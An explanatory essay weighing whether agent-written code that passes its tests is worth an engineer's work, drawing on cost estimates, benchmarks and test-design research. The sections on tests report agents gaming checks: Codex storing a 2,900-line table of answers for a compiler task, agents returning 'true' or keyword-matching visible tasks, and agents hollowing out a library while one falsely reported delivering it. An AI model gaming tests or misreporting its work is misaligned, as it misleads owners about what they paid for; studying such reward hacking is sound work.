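# Is AI-generated code that passes its tests worth as much as a well-paid engineer's work?

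## The claim and the argument behind it

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the files that make up a program), edits those files, runs programs and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. Some teams now have agents write most or all of their new code, and on many tasks an agent costs far less than the software engineer who would otherwise do the work. Companies could therefore save a lot of money if the agent's code is worth as much as the engineer's. People who think the two are worth the same usually argue that if the agent's code passes its tests, the buyer has got what an engineer would have delivered.

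Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but its program charges for shipping on an order of exactly $50. The faulty line checks whether the total is more than $50 instead of at least $50. The shop gives the bug to both an engineer and an AI agent, and both fixes pass its tests. The engineer's fix took an hour and cost $120, while the agent's took a few minutes and cost $1.

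Those prices are invented but plausible. Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a chart by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can finish, to estimate what agents cost for work that takes a human engineer an hour. The engineer cost about $120, while agents cost between 40 cents and $40 at their most economical task length. Near the longest tasks they could manage, where they fail half the time, the cost rose steeply, reaching $350 an hour for OpenAI's o3. Ord suspected that the chart overstated the prices of OpenAI's models, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Agents are much cheaper for short, well-defined jobs like the shipping bug, but on long jobs that advantage can disappear.

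Now suppose the two fixes differ. One replaces "greater than" with "at least". The other keeps the old comparison and adds an exception that makes shipping free when the total equals 50. Customers can't tell them apart, because every order gets the same fee under either. A year later the shop lowers its threshold to $40. With the first fix, someone changes one number. With the second, someone changes the first 50 but overlooks the other, so the old bug returns and orders of exactly $40 are charged for shipping. Either fix could be the agent's, since people write clumsy exceptions too.

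### How a change becomes part of a program

After writing the code, the author runs the test suite, a set of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and check the results. One test for the shop might enter a $50 order and check that the shipping charge is zero. Passing code is code that passes every test in the suite, whether or not anyone has read it.

The author then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the codebase. Another engineer reviews the change, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. If all goes well, a maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase and decides which changes go in, merges it into the codebase. Users get the change only when the owner releases a new version. After the release comes maintenance, which means repairing faults, adding features, and keeping up with changes in everything the program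 depends on. It lasts as long as the software does. The change to the shipping threshold a year later was maintenance, and it was the first time the difference between the two fixes caused anyone trouble.

Agents can now take on nearly all of these steps. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, described a product that a small team at OpenAI built over five months with the company's coding agent, Codex, and no hand-written code. From a single prompt, the agent can reproduce a reported bug, record a video of the failure, write the fix, check it by running the application, record a second video, open a pull request, respond to comments from people and other agents, repair a broken build, and merge. It hands over to a human only when a decision requires judgement. Engineers may review pull requests but don't have to. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, completed about 1,500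 pull requests and roughly a million lines of code, in what Lopopolo estimates was a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken. Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on the tooling the team built around that one codebase, and that others should not expect the same without a similar investment.

### Three premises

The case for equivalence is short enough to set out in full.

1. Passing its tests shows that a piece of code does what its owner asked for.
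2. Two pieces of code that do what the owner asked for are worth the same to the owner.
3. An engineer's pay buys code of that kind and little else.

Therefore, agent code that passes its tests is worth as much to a buyer as the engineer's work.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the shop's two fixes are equivalent. But the conclusion compares code with a person's work, so it also depends on premise 3. If premise 3 is false, the shop could receive identical code from both sources and still lose something by letting the engineer go. The argument also leaves out price. If all three premises hold and the agent is cheaper, the buyer should prefer the agent, so the claim of equivalence can be too weak as well as too strong. The next section, on economic equivalence, covers how to count value and cost for a fair comparison.

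Everyday practice supports premise 1. Engineers treat a clean test run as the normal sign that a change works, and an owner who wants more assurance can write more tests. But tests check only a sample of cases. The shop's suite might try orders of $49.99, $50 and $60, and a program that got those three right and everything else wrong would pass. The section on tests covers how much a pass reveals about the untried cases. The section on maintainers' decisions is also relevant to premise 1, since a maintainer who rejects a passing change may have asked for something that no test checked.

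The obvious support for premise 2 is that customers never see source code. Lopopolo's team offers a less obvious argument. Its code does not always suit human taste in style, which the team accepts as long as the code is correct, maintainable, and legible to later runs of the agent. If agents will also do the maintenance, a human reader's dislike of the code does not matter to the owner. This is a serious argument, but the code must still be maintainable. The exception added in the shop's second fix would trip up an agent that overlooked it, just as it tripped up a person. The sections on maintainers' decisions, building on agent code later, architecture, and the costs of unreviewed code test premise 2 over longer and longer stretches of a program's life. One case in the architecture section is a C compiler that agents wrote for about $20,000.

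Few people would state premise 3 so crudely, but many rely on it. Anyone who compares an agent's cost for a task with an engineer's wage for it, as in Ord's hourly figures, treats the finished task as all that the wage pays for. To test this premise, the section on regulated software covers who is responsible for the code, and the section on the way from written code to software in use covers how much of the job is writing code.

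### Strong and weak forms

The boldest public statement of the view came in February 2026 from StrongDM, a company whose software controls who may get into a firm's computer systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by its co-founder and chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), set two rules for the company's AI team, that humans must not write code and that humans must not review it. A third rule held that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) had "room for improvement". McCarthy's reason was a change in the models. Before late 2024, according to McCarthy, an agent that kept working on the same program accumulated errors until the program collapsed. With a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 that October, correct steps began to build on one another. StrongDM described the result on its blog as what happens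 when "validation replaces code review".

McCarthy rejects premise 1 as it stands, even though these rules look like the three premises made into company policy. Early on, the team's agents found that `return true` passes a narrowly written test while doing nothing useful, and McCarthy concluded that tests "were not enough". The team moved to scenarios, descriptions of how a customer would use the product, which it often stores outside the codebase. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents' loop runs until these held-back scenarios pass and keep passing. StrongDM therefore defends the view that code needs no human reader if it passes good enough checks. Although the company forbids its own engineers to read the code, its view is weaker than the strong form of the claim, on which any passing code will do, whoever wrote the tests.

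The programmer Simon Willison was impressed when he visited the StrongDM team in October 2025, but he still had doubts about its approach. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) asked how a ban on code review could be sensible when language models are so prone to mistakes no human would make, and remarked that security software is the last place one would expect unread code. He also balked at the cost of about $20,000 a month per engineer. That is about $1,000 per working day, roughly what one more engineer would earn at Ord's $120 an hour. The agents therefore have to produce as much value as a second engineer just to break even. They may well do so, but a saving can't be taken for granted.

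A weaker claim is that agent code that passes its tests is equivalent to an engineer's *if the tests are very good*. The best evidence for it is a rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. The test suite made over a million checks, and Sumner merged the new version only once every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. The tokens would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken three engineers a year, which comes to $720,000 at $120 an hour and 2,000 hours each. Sumner, who created Bun, has an interest in the result as an employee of Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, but is unusually frank about what went wrong.

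Nineteen known regressions (changes that break something that used to work) got through the million checks, and the team has since fixed them. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that the old one still has. A translation is about the most favorable case for premise 1, because the old program already defines what the new one must do. The code was also reviewed before it was merged. Sumner had separate copies of Claude search every change for faults, watched their output for most of the 11 days, read much of the new code by hand beside the old, and did not yet trust the merged version enough to release it. Sumner says that nobody would have spent the three engineer-years, and that the realistic alternative was to go on fixing bugs one at a time. For work like that, the agent should be compared with leaving the translation undone, not with engineers doing it.

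Another weaker claim is that agent code is equivalent *given human review*. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes a scale by Dan Shapiro that shows how widely the amount of review can vary. Low on the scale, a person uses AI for unimportant snippets and reads all of them. Further up, AI writes most of the code and the developer becomes a full-time reviewer. At the top, which Shapiro calls the dark factory, no human looks at the code. The claim with review is easier to believe than the others, but the argument loses most of its interest because the buyer now pays for both an agent and an engineer to review its code. Whether the pair costs less than the engineer alone depends on how long the review takes.

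The claim may also hold only for some kinds of software. Lopopolo's team lets changes in with few checks because its agents can correct mistakes quickly and easily, and it says the same policy would be irresponsible where changes come slowly. Its product was an internal beta, where mistakes are much easier to undo than in a program that guards a bank's passwords.

### Judgement and responsibility

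Opponents dispute premise 3. They argue that an engineer is paid to decide what the software should do and to answer for it afterwards, and that the code is a by-product. Dubey (2026) runs a small agency with more than 100 WordPress plugins and themes, where agents write a large share of the code. In *Developer's Job When AI Agents Write the Code*, Dubey finds that the developer's job has become deciding what to build, checking what the agents built, and owning what ships. Osmani (2026) takes the same side in *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*, as does *Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo on Martin Fowler's software website. *Harness Engineering* argues that the tests, tools and instructions around an agent should direct human effort to where it matters most, and need not aim to remove it.

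The companies that have gone furthest with agents still pay engineers for their judgement, but no longer for typing code. OpenAI's engineers choose what to work on, turn users' complaints into criteria that a fix must meet, and check the outcome. StrongDM's *Factory* reserves human effort for stating what the software is for and correcting the system as a whole.

Responsibility is harder to hand over to agents than the coding. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), a commentary on StrongDM's rules, points out that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. It accepts that agent code may turn out better than human code, but warns that when the code fails, nobody will know why or how to repair it, because the people who could have worked it out will have stopped reading code years before.

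A defender of equivalence can fairly reply that most changes need very little judgement. Someone had to notice that the shop's program broke the shop's promise and decide that this mattered, but the fix needed hardly any judgement after that, so premise 3 is close to true for a bug of that size. For a whole job, the answer depends on how much of the work is producing passing code. If an engineer costs $4,800 for a 40-hour week and spends half of it producing such code, agents that did that half for free would save the employer $2,400. The other $2,400 would still pay for deciding what to do, checking the code and answering for the result. The saving would shrink if there were much more code to check, but the employer may gain far more than $2,400 if the engineer spends the freed half-week directing agents on work that nobody had time for before.

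## What it means for two pieces of work to be economically equivalent

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what it means for two pieces of code to be worth the same to their owner. Two pieces of work are economically equivalent if they have the same net value to a buyer, which is what the work is worth to the buyer minus all the present and future costs it causes. A buyer who knew all these amounts would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

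For a change to a program, the sum looks like this:

> Net value = benefit − cost of writing, review and repair − later upkeep − expected loss from failures − cost of audit evidence

The benefit is what the change earns or saves for its owner. For the shop with the shipping bug, that means keeping customers who would otherwise have complained or bought elsewhere. Writing, review and repair cover all the work before the change enters the codebase, including the time a person spends reading and fixing an agent's code. Upkeep is the future work the change causes. Some of it is unavoidable, and the rest, which engineers call technical debt, comes from how the author made the change, as with the forgotten exception in the shop's second fix. Audit evidence means records of who wrote, checked and approved the code. A shop may need almost none, while a medical device maker may need a lot.

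The expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost, so a 1% chance of losing $50,000 counts as $500. That figure is reasonable for a company that makes hundreds of changes and can absorb a bad one. A company that would go bankrupt from a $50,000 loss should count the same risk as more than $500, so identical code can be worth less to a small company than to a large one.

An agent's own bill is the easiest of these costs to see. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, points out that the others are spread across test runs, security scans, reviewers' attention, rework and incidents after release. Bhati proposes counting a change as output only once it has passed review, testing and security checks, been deployed, and worked in operation. The paper calls the cost of all that checking the "Verification Tax". This is an accounting proposal, and Bhati offers no new measurements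 to support it. Under this rule, code that has only passed its tests does not yet count as output.

### What equivalence is easily confused with

Two programs behave the same if they give the same output for every input. The shop's two fixes behaved the same until the threshold changed, but they weren't economically equivalent, because one left more work for later. Programs can also behave differently and still be economically equivalent, for instance if they word an error message differently and the owner likes both versions.

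Two pieces of work can have the same price without being equivalent, since two contractors who both charge $960 can deliver work of very different value. And if an agent and an engineer produce identical code for $1 and $120, the code is equivalent but the purchases are not, because the buyer saves $119 by using the agent. Exact equivalence will therefore be rare. In practice, a buyer wants to know which of the two has the higher net value, and by how much.

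Hours saved are a poor substitute for either. An agent that saves an engineer eight hours saves the employer $960 only if the employer pays for eight fewer hours, or if the engineer does something worth $960 with them. (Estimates of the hours saved come in the section on the way from written code to software in use.)

Replacement cost, the amount a buyer would have to pay someone else for the same thing, is the most tempting of these measures because it is easy to work out. For the Bun translation, it was $720,000, the cost of three engineers for a year. A buyer would not sensibly pay more than that, since engineers could do the work at that price. But replacement cost doesn't measure the benefit to the buyer, so it doesn't show that the agents produced $720,000 of value. By Sumner's account, the company would never have paid that much, which suggests that it put the benefit below $720,000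 or had better uses for three engineers.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, a change is worth $3,000 to its owner. An engineer takes eight hours to make it at $120 an hour, including a colleague's review, and it then needs $200 of upkeep a year for five years. An agent could write the same change for $20, and the owner could then either pay a person for two hours of review and repair or skip them. Suppose for now that the upkeep, the risk of failure and the audit costs are the same in every case.

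| | Engineer | Agent with review | Agent without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Writing | $960 | $20 | $20 |
| Review and repair | included above | $240 | $0 |
| Upkeep over five years | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Net value | $1,040 | $1,740 | $1,980 |

The agent with review comes out $700 ahead of the engineer. Over five years, that is $140 a year, so the agent's advantage disappears if its code costs $340 a year to maintain instead of $200, an increase of 70%. Over ten years, the break-even point would fall to $270 a year.

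Review and repair could also take longer than two hours. If upkeep were equal, the agent would keep its advantage until they took nearly eight hours, about as long as the engineer needed for the whole job. The section on maintainers' decisions reports how long people have needed to repair agents' changes.

Without review, the agent saves $940 per change compared with an engineer, but the expected loss from failures may be higher. If a serious failure would cost $50,000, raising its probability by 1.9 percentage points wipes out that saving. Nobody can detect that difference from a single change, but it becomes visible over many. A team that merged 1,500 such changes without review would save $1.41 million, and about 28 extra failures would cancel it.

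By the same arithmetic, a two-hour review costs $240, so reviewing every change pays for itself if it prevents one $50,000 failure in about every 208 changes, even if it doesn't reduce upkeep costs. If the worst likely failure costs $500, review would have to prevent one in about every second change, and the owner might reasonably skip it.

Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, did a much larger version of this calculation by simulating whole teams. In each round, people and agents add features, introduce bugs, and fix the bugs they know about. Neglected design and documentation slow later rounds. People also lose time supervising agents, and every bug left in a release costs the company money. Herbold then searched for the cheapest team that could keep up with demand for new features in each of 432 scenarios with different wages, agents and bug costs.

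Bugs that reached users cost more than either people or tokens, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than teams of people alone. Weaker agents gave no consistent saving, and a low price per token did little to make up for poor work. Even the cheapest teams mostly spent more on people than on agents. These results come from a simulation and depend on the failure rates and prices that Herbold put in, so they don't show how large any particular company's costs would be. They do suggest that comparing only the agent's $20 with the engineer's $960 leaves out the largest cost, which is bugs that reach users.

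### What an engineer costs

Ord's figure of $120 an hour looks reasonable for a well-paid engineer, based on official figures for the United States. The median wage for software developers was $135,980 a year in May 2025, and the best-paid tenth earned more than $214,670, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Employers also pay for benefits such as paid leave, which made up 30% of the cost of staff in private industry in June 2026, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026).

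If that share holds for software, a developer on the median wage costs an employer about $194,000 a year, or $93 for each of 2,080 paid hours, and one at the bottom of the best-paid tenth costs about $147 an hour. Ord's $120 corresponds to a salary of roughly $175,000. The break-even point varies less than the hourly rate. If upkeep of the engineer's code stays at $200 a year, the agent with review in the worked example breaks even when its code costs about $310 a year to maintain against the median developer, and $370 against the expensive one.

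The same figures bear on premise 3, that an engineer's pay buys passing code and little else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists analysing users' needs and designing systems among developers' duties, and says that "writing code is not their primary responsibility". It counts computer programmers, who write, modify and test code, as a separate occupation with a median wage of $100,390. The median for developers is about $35,600 higher, which suggests that employers pay for something besides code. This is only a rough sign, because the two groups may also differ in experience and industry.

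The price of agents could also change the comparison. Bhati cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the cost of AI coding could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, as agents use more tokens and vendors charge by consumption. Bhati rightly treats this as a guess about budgets. At $20 a change, a company would have to buy a great many changes to spend that much, and it might get far more than one developer's output for the money.

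### A throwaway script and a payroll system

The definition should give sensible answers in extreme cases, such as a script that renames 4,000 product photos and will never be run again. The owner values the result at $300. If an engineer spends two hours on it, the net value is $60. If an agent does it for $2 and somebody spends ten minutes ($20) checking the photos, the net value is $278. The script needs no upkeep and will never be audited, and how the code is written doesn't matter because nobody will open it again. The owner can also see the whole result, which a test suite rarely shows. Premises 1 and 2 are close to true here, and the agent is the better buy. The main risk is that the script overwrites some photos, and copying the folder first deals with that.

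Suppose a company needs a payroll system that it will keep for ten years. An engineer would take 400 hours to build it, at a cost of $48,000. Agents would write it for $1,000, and human review and repair would take another 100 hours and cost $12,000. Using agents would save the company $35,000 at the start, or $3,500 for each year of the system's life. About 29 extra hours of engineers' maintenance a year would cancel that saving. A single error that overpaid 700 people by $50 each would also cancel the full $35,000 if the company never recovered the money. Tax rules and pay scales change often, so engineers will have to change the code repeatedly, and if it is badly written, each change could cost more.

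The engineer who spent 400 hours on the system would also understand it when the first wrong payslip turned up. That knowledge lowers upkeep and expected losses, so it counts toward the value of the engineer's work. Even if the agents had produced exactly the same files, the company could get less net value from them because it would have nobody who knew them well.

Even if the code will be used for a long time, the engineer's version isn't necessarily worth more, because agents can do maintenance too. At $10 for an hour's worth of human work, which is well within the range Ord estimated for agents, those 29 extra hours a year would cost $290 instead of $3,500. The case for the engineer would then depend mostly on the chance of an expensive mistake and on who could explain the system to an auditor. The section on building on agent-written code examines whether agents can maintain it that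 cheaply.

### SWE-Lancer and the price of passing code

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models) that OpenAI released in 2025, tries to put a dollar value on passing code. Its 1,488 tasks come from real freelance jobs at Expensify, an expense-tracking software company that hires through the online marketplace Upwork. The fees ranged from $250 for simple bug fixes to $32,000 for complex features and totaled about $1 million. OpenAI scored each model by adding up the fees for the tasks it completed.

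*Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*, Engineering Enablement's newsletter summary of OpenAI's paper, describes two kinds of task. In the coding tasks, the model received a description of the problem and access to the codebase, and had to write the fix or feature. The work ranged from 15-minute repairs to features that take weeks. OpenAI paid 100 professional engineers to write the tests and check each one in three rounds. According to Expensify, the tests imitate a real user's path through the app, which makes them harder to game than tests of isolated pieces of code. In the management tasks, the model read several freelancers' proposals for a job and earned credit if it picked the same one as the real manager.

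Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of the first round, earned about $403,000 across both kinds of task. It succeeded on 47% of the management tasks but only 21.1% of the coding tasks, so a large part of its earnings came from choosing well among other people's ideas.

In the first round, OpenAI's o1 solved 16.5% of tasks with one try and 46.5% with seven. The researchers used their tests to identify which tries had worked. A buyer without such good tests would have to read the solutions and try them out to find one that works, and the net value sum should count that work as review.

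Scores have risen a great deal since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported 81.4% on the coding tasks of SWE-Lancer Diamond, up from 74.6% for GPT-5.2. Diamond is the part of the dataset that OpenAI released publicly, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*. The 21.1% was for the full set, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 81.4%. Expensify's code is also public, and some of its past fixes may be in the models' training data. Even allowing generously for both problems, agents have gone in about a year from failing most of this paid work to passing the tests on most of it.

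That makes the meaning of the fee more important than it was when models failed. A fee is a price, and the buyer's benefit should be higher than the price, or there would be no point in buying. Expensify also paid for more than code that passes its tests. Under the 2026 version of its guide for contributors, a freelancer reproduces the bug and writes a proposal that explains its root cause, and a reviewer chooses among the competing proposals. The chosen freelancer writes the code and tests it on phones and in browsers, and then two reviewers check it. Expensify releases the change to a trial version and then to all users, and pays at least seven days after that. If the change has broken something, Expensify withholds payment until the fault is gone.

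Under the current terms, a freelancer earns $250 for a fix after two reviewers have accepted it and it has run for a week without breaking anything, though the terms may have been different when freelancers did the jobs in SWE-Lancer. A model was credited with the same $250 as soon as its code passed the tests. The credit is therefore too high by whatever the model would have lost in review or during the week in use.

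The fee also leaves out the work of Expensify's own staff. If they spend two hours describing a bug, choosing a proposal and reviewing the result, that adds $186 at the median developer's $93 an hour, so a $250 fix costs the company $436. An agent that replaced the freelancer for $5 would cut the total to $191, a saving of 56%, compared with 98% if only the fee is counted. The calculation doesn't include upkeep after the first week.

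Past fees also go out of date. If agents can make a $250 fix for $5, Expensify will soon stop paying $250 for it, although the fix is worth as much to its users as before. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is already shifting as AI use grows, with larger budgets for AI-related projects. A sum of past fees therefore measures the work's replacement cost before agents arrived.

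A second benchmark uses a standard closer to a real buyer's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers 240 freelance projects worth $143,991, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, including some web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Most of the index isn't about code, so its low scores are weak evidence of how good coding agents are. It also leaves out projects that need contact with the client or evaluation over a long period. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more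 useful as scores on such benchmarks rise, but find the tasks too neatly defined for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job without people. SWE-Lancer's tasks are also neatly defined, since somebody had already noticed and described the bug.

The index does directly compare an automatic check with a buyer's judgement. Its makers built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and tuned it until it agreed with them, overall, on older models. On newer models it was far too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver both a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

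## What passing the tests shows about a program

Passing its tests shows that a program gives the right answer in the cases tested. This is not enough to establish Premise 1, because the program's owner also cares about the cases nobody tested.

Suppose the shop wants a function that checks discount codes. The only test enters a valid code, SPRING10, and expects the answer "true". A function that ignores its input and always returns "true" will pass. It would fail a second test that enters an expired code and expects "false".

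A sorting routine can go wrong less obviously. One simple method goes through a list and swaps any neighboring items that are in the wrong order. If the routine stops after two passes, it still sorts every list of up to three items, so no number of tests on lists that short will reveal the fault. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, the routine returns 2, 1, 3, 4. It correctly sorts 18 of the 24 possible orderings of four different items, but only about 1 in 277 orderings of ten.

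In a simple case, a program's n tests are a random sample of its real uses. If the program is wrong in a fraction p of those uses, its chance of passing every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that is wrong 1% of the time passes ten such tests 90% of the time, but passes 300 of them only 5% of the time. Passing 300 tests is therefore good evidence that the program fails in fewer than 1% of uses, but almost no evidence against a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

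Good testers do better than random sampling because they know where mistakes are common. If one order in 500 comes to exactly $50, the shop would need about 1,500 random orders to be 95% sure of hitting its old bug. An engineer who tests the $50 boundary finds it with one. But the formula behind the 1,500 figure also assumes that nobody wrote the code to fit the tests. A program that stores the expected answers and returns them will pass any number of tests.

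### When the author can see the tests

Hidden tests guard against this because whoever writes the code cannot see them while working. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used them to find out how much passing visible tests shows about code written by an agent. Its 30 tasks ranged from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each required feature separately. The hidden tests checked the same features in combination, without adding to the written requirements.

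Almost every agent came close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs whose model solution took fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those whose model solution took more than 25,000.

One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables, group rows, and filter the groups, but separate pieces of code did each job and shared no record of which columns existed, so a query that needed all three failed. This kind of failure was common. Deliberate cheating was rare but extreme. When asked to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions, OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line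 table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current agents may do better than those in the study, which date from early 2026 or before.

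Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued the score at the expense of the task. That is too strong, since hidden tests can also be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026) shows how to separate the two explanations by scoring the best-known designs for concrete buildings on both the visible and the hidden cases. The agents' scores fell further than those designs' scores, but about half of the extra drop came from the size of the buildings, which counts for more in the hidden cases. The distinction matters less to a buyer, because code that fails on ordinary combinations of features is worth less than its test report suggests, whether the agent took a shortcut or found the task too hard.

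The gap is narrower on smaller pieces of code. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test, including security tests, failed hidden ones. Letting the agent try again did not help when its code had already passed the visible tests. In one set of 55 attempts, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash never revised its code because all of it had passed, but five of the programs then failed the hidden tests. Engineers' code would fail some hidden tests too, so these figures do not measure how far agents fall short of people.

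### What a target leaves out

Zhao and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The care that makes code pass its tests normally also makes it work elsewhere, but an author who aims at the tests can pass them without that care.

A program can get worse at tasks its tests don't cover even as its test score rises. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other AI agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that recognized the visible kinds of task by keyword and followed a prepared recipe for each. The score on the visible tasks rose by 59.4 points, while the score on the hidden ones fell by 15.1.

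Economists had already worked out when this happens to people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher can focus on basic skills, which exams measure, or on curiosity and clear writing, which they don't. In the model, a worker puts an amount t₁ into the measured activity and t₂ into the unmeasured one. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate α times the measured result. The worker will willingly do a certain amount of work for the fixed sum alone, and doesn't mind how it is divided between the two activities.

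If the two activities draw on the same attention, any bonus upsets that division. Moving an hour from t₂ to t₁ costs the worker nothing and raises the pay, so t₂ drops to zero. If the job is worthless without some t₂, the best bonus is none at all, even when the employer can measure t₁ perfectly well. In general, the best bonus rate is

> α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more of each activity. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each activity becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much doing more of one adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of chance in the measurement. The top line matters most to the argument. If B₁ and B₂ are both 10, the top line equals 5 when C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, because the activities compete, and 15 when C₁₂ is minus half of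 C₂₂, because each activity makes the other easier.

Companies pay engineers salaries instead of a fee per passing test partly because changes in a codebase's value are hard to measure. The damage from a careless change may not appear for years. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer owns an asset like this, a fixed wage keeps the employee from neglecting it. An AI agent that works until the tests pass is more like an engineer paid per passing test.

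The comparison has limits because an agent doesn't get tired or earn wages, and giving the untested parts a little more attention takes only some extra tokens. Often the easiest way to pass a good test is to write code that works, in which case the two activities help each other. Experiments are needed to find out whether they compete in practice.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, ran an experiment at Microsoft. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call. The 222 tests could check the table only through a demonstration app that displayed it. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered genuine libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it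 passed. The agents ran the tests in eleven of those twelve runs and passed 221 or 222.

In seven of those eleven runs, however, the demonstration app did some of the library's work, and the library's own version was either missing or unused. This happened in every GPT-5.5 run that used the tests and in two of Claude's six. In one of the seven, the agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but reported that it had delivered the components. Some of the instructions had told the agents to treat the tests as an aid and "not as the goal".

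Eighteen runs on one task are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they show that hiding the contents of the tests isn't enough to prevent it if the agent can keep checking its score. A correct library would have passed all the tests. A company that wanted the table in ten of its products would have received code that got a perfect score but that it couldn't reuse.

### Tests that fail good code

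Tests can also make code look worse than it is. The clearest evidence comes from two benchmarks that AI companies long used to compare coding agents. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 past bug fixes from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Its change must pass the tests that came with the original human fix and must not break a selection of older ones.

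Tests written for one particular fix can reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one suite loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human author had happened to choose, so a correct solution that used another name crashed before the tests began. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

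The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were hard for a model. The flawed problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of the 500, already above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. An engineer with only the same description would also have failed many of the tests for these problems.

The same audit found that all of the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word, so these were probably in their training data. This raised the models' scores, while the faulty tests lowered them, and nobody can say exactly how far the two errors cancel out.

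OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and some task descriptions omit things the tests require. Human reviewers also judged that the tests for 9.4% of all the tasks checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

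Ordinary test suites get far less scrutiny than a famous benchmark, so they presumably have both kinds of fault. An overly strict test also costs the owner money, because somebody reworks or throws away code that was already right.

### Tests that agents write

Agents increasingly write the tests as well as the code. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's, all in open-source projects. It used a program to check each file for signs of quality, without running the tests.

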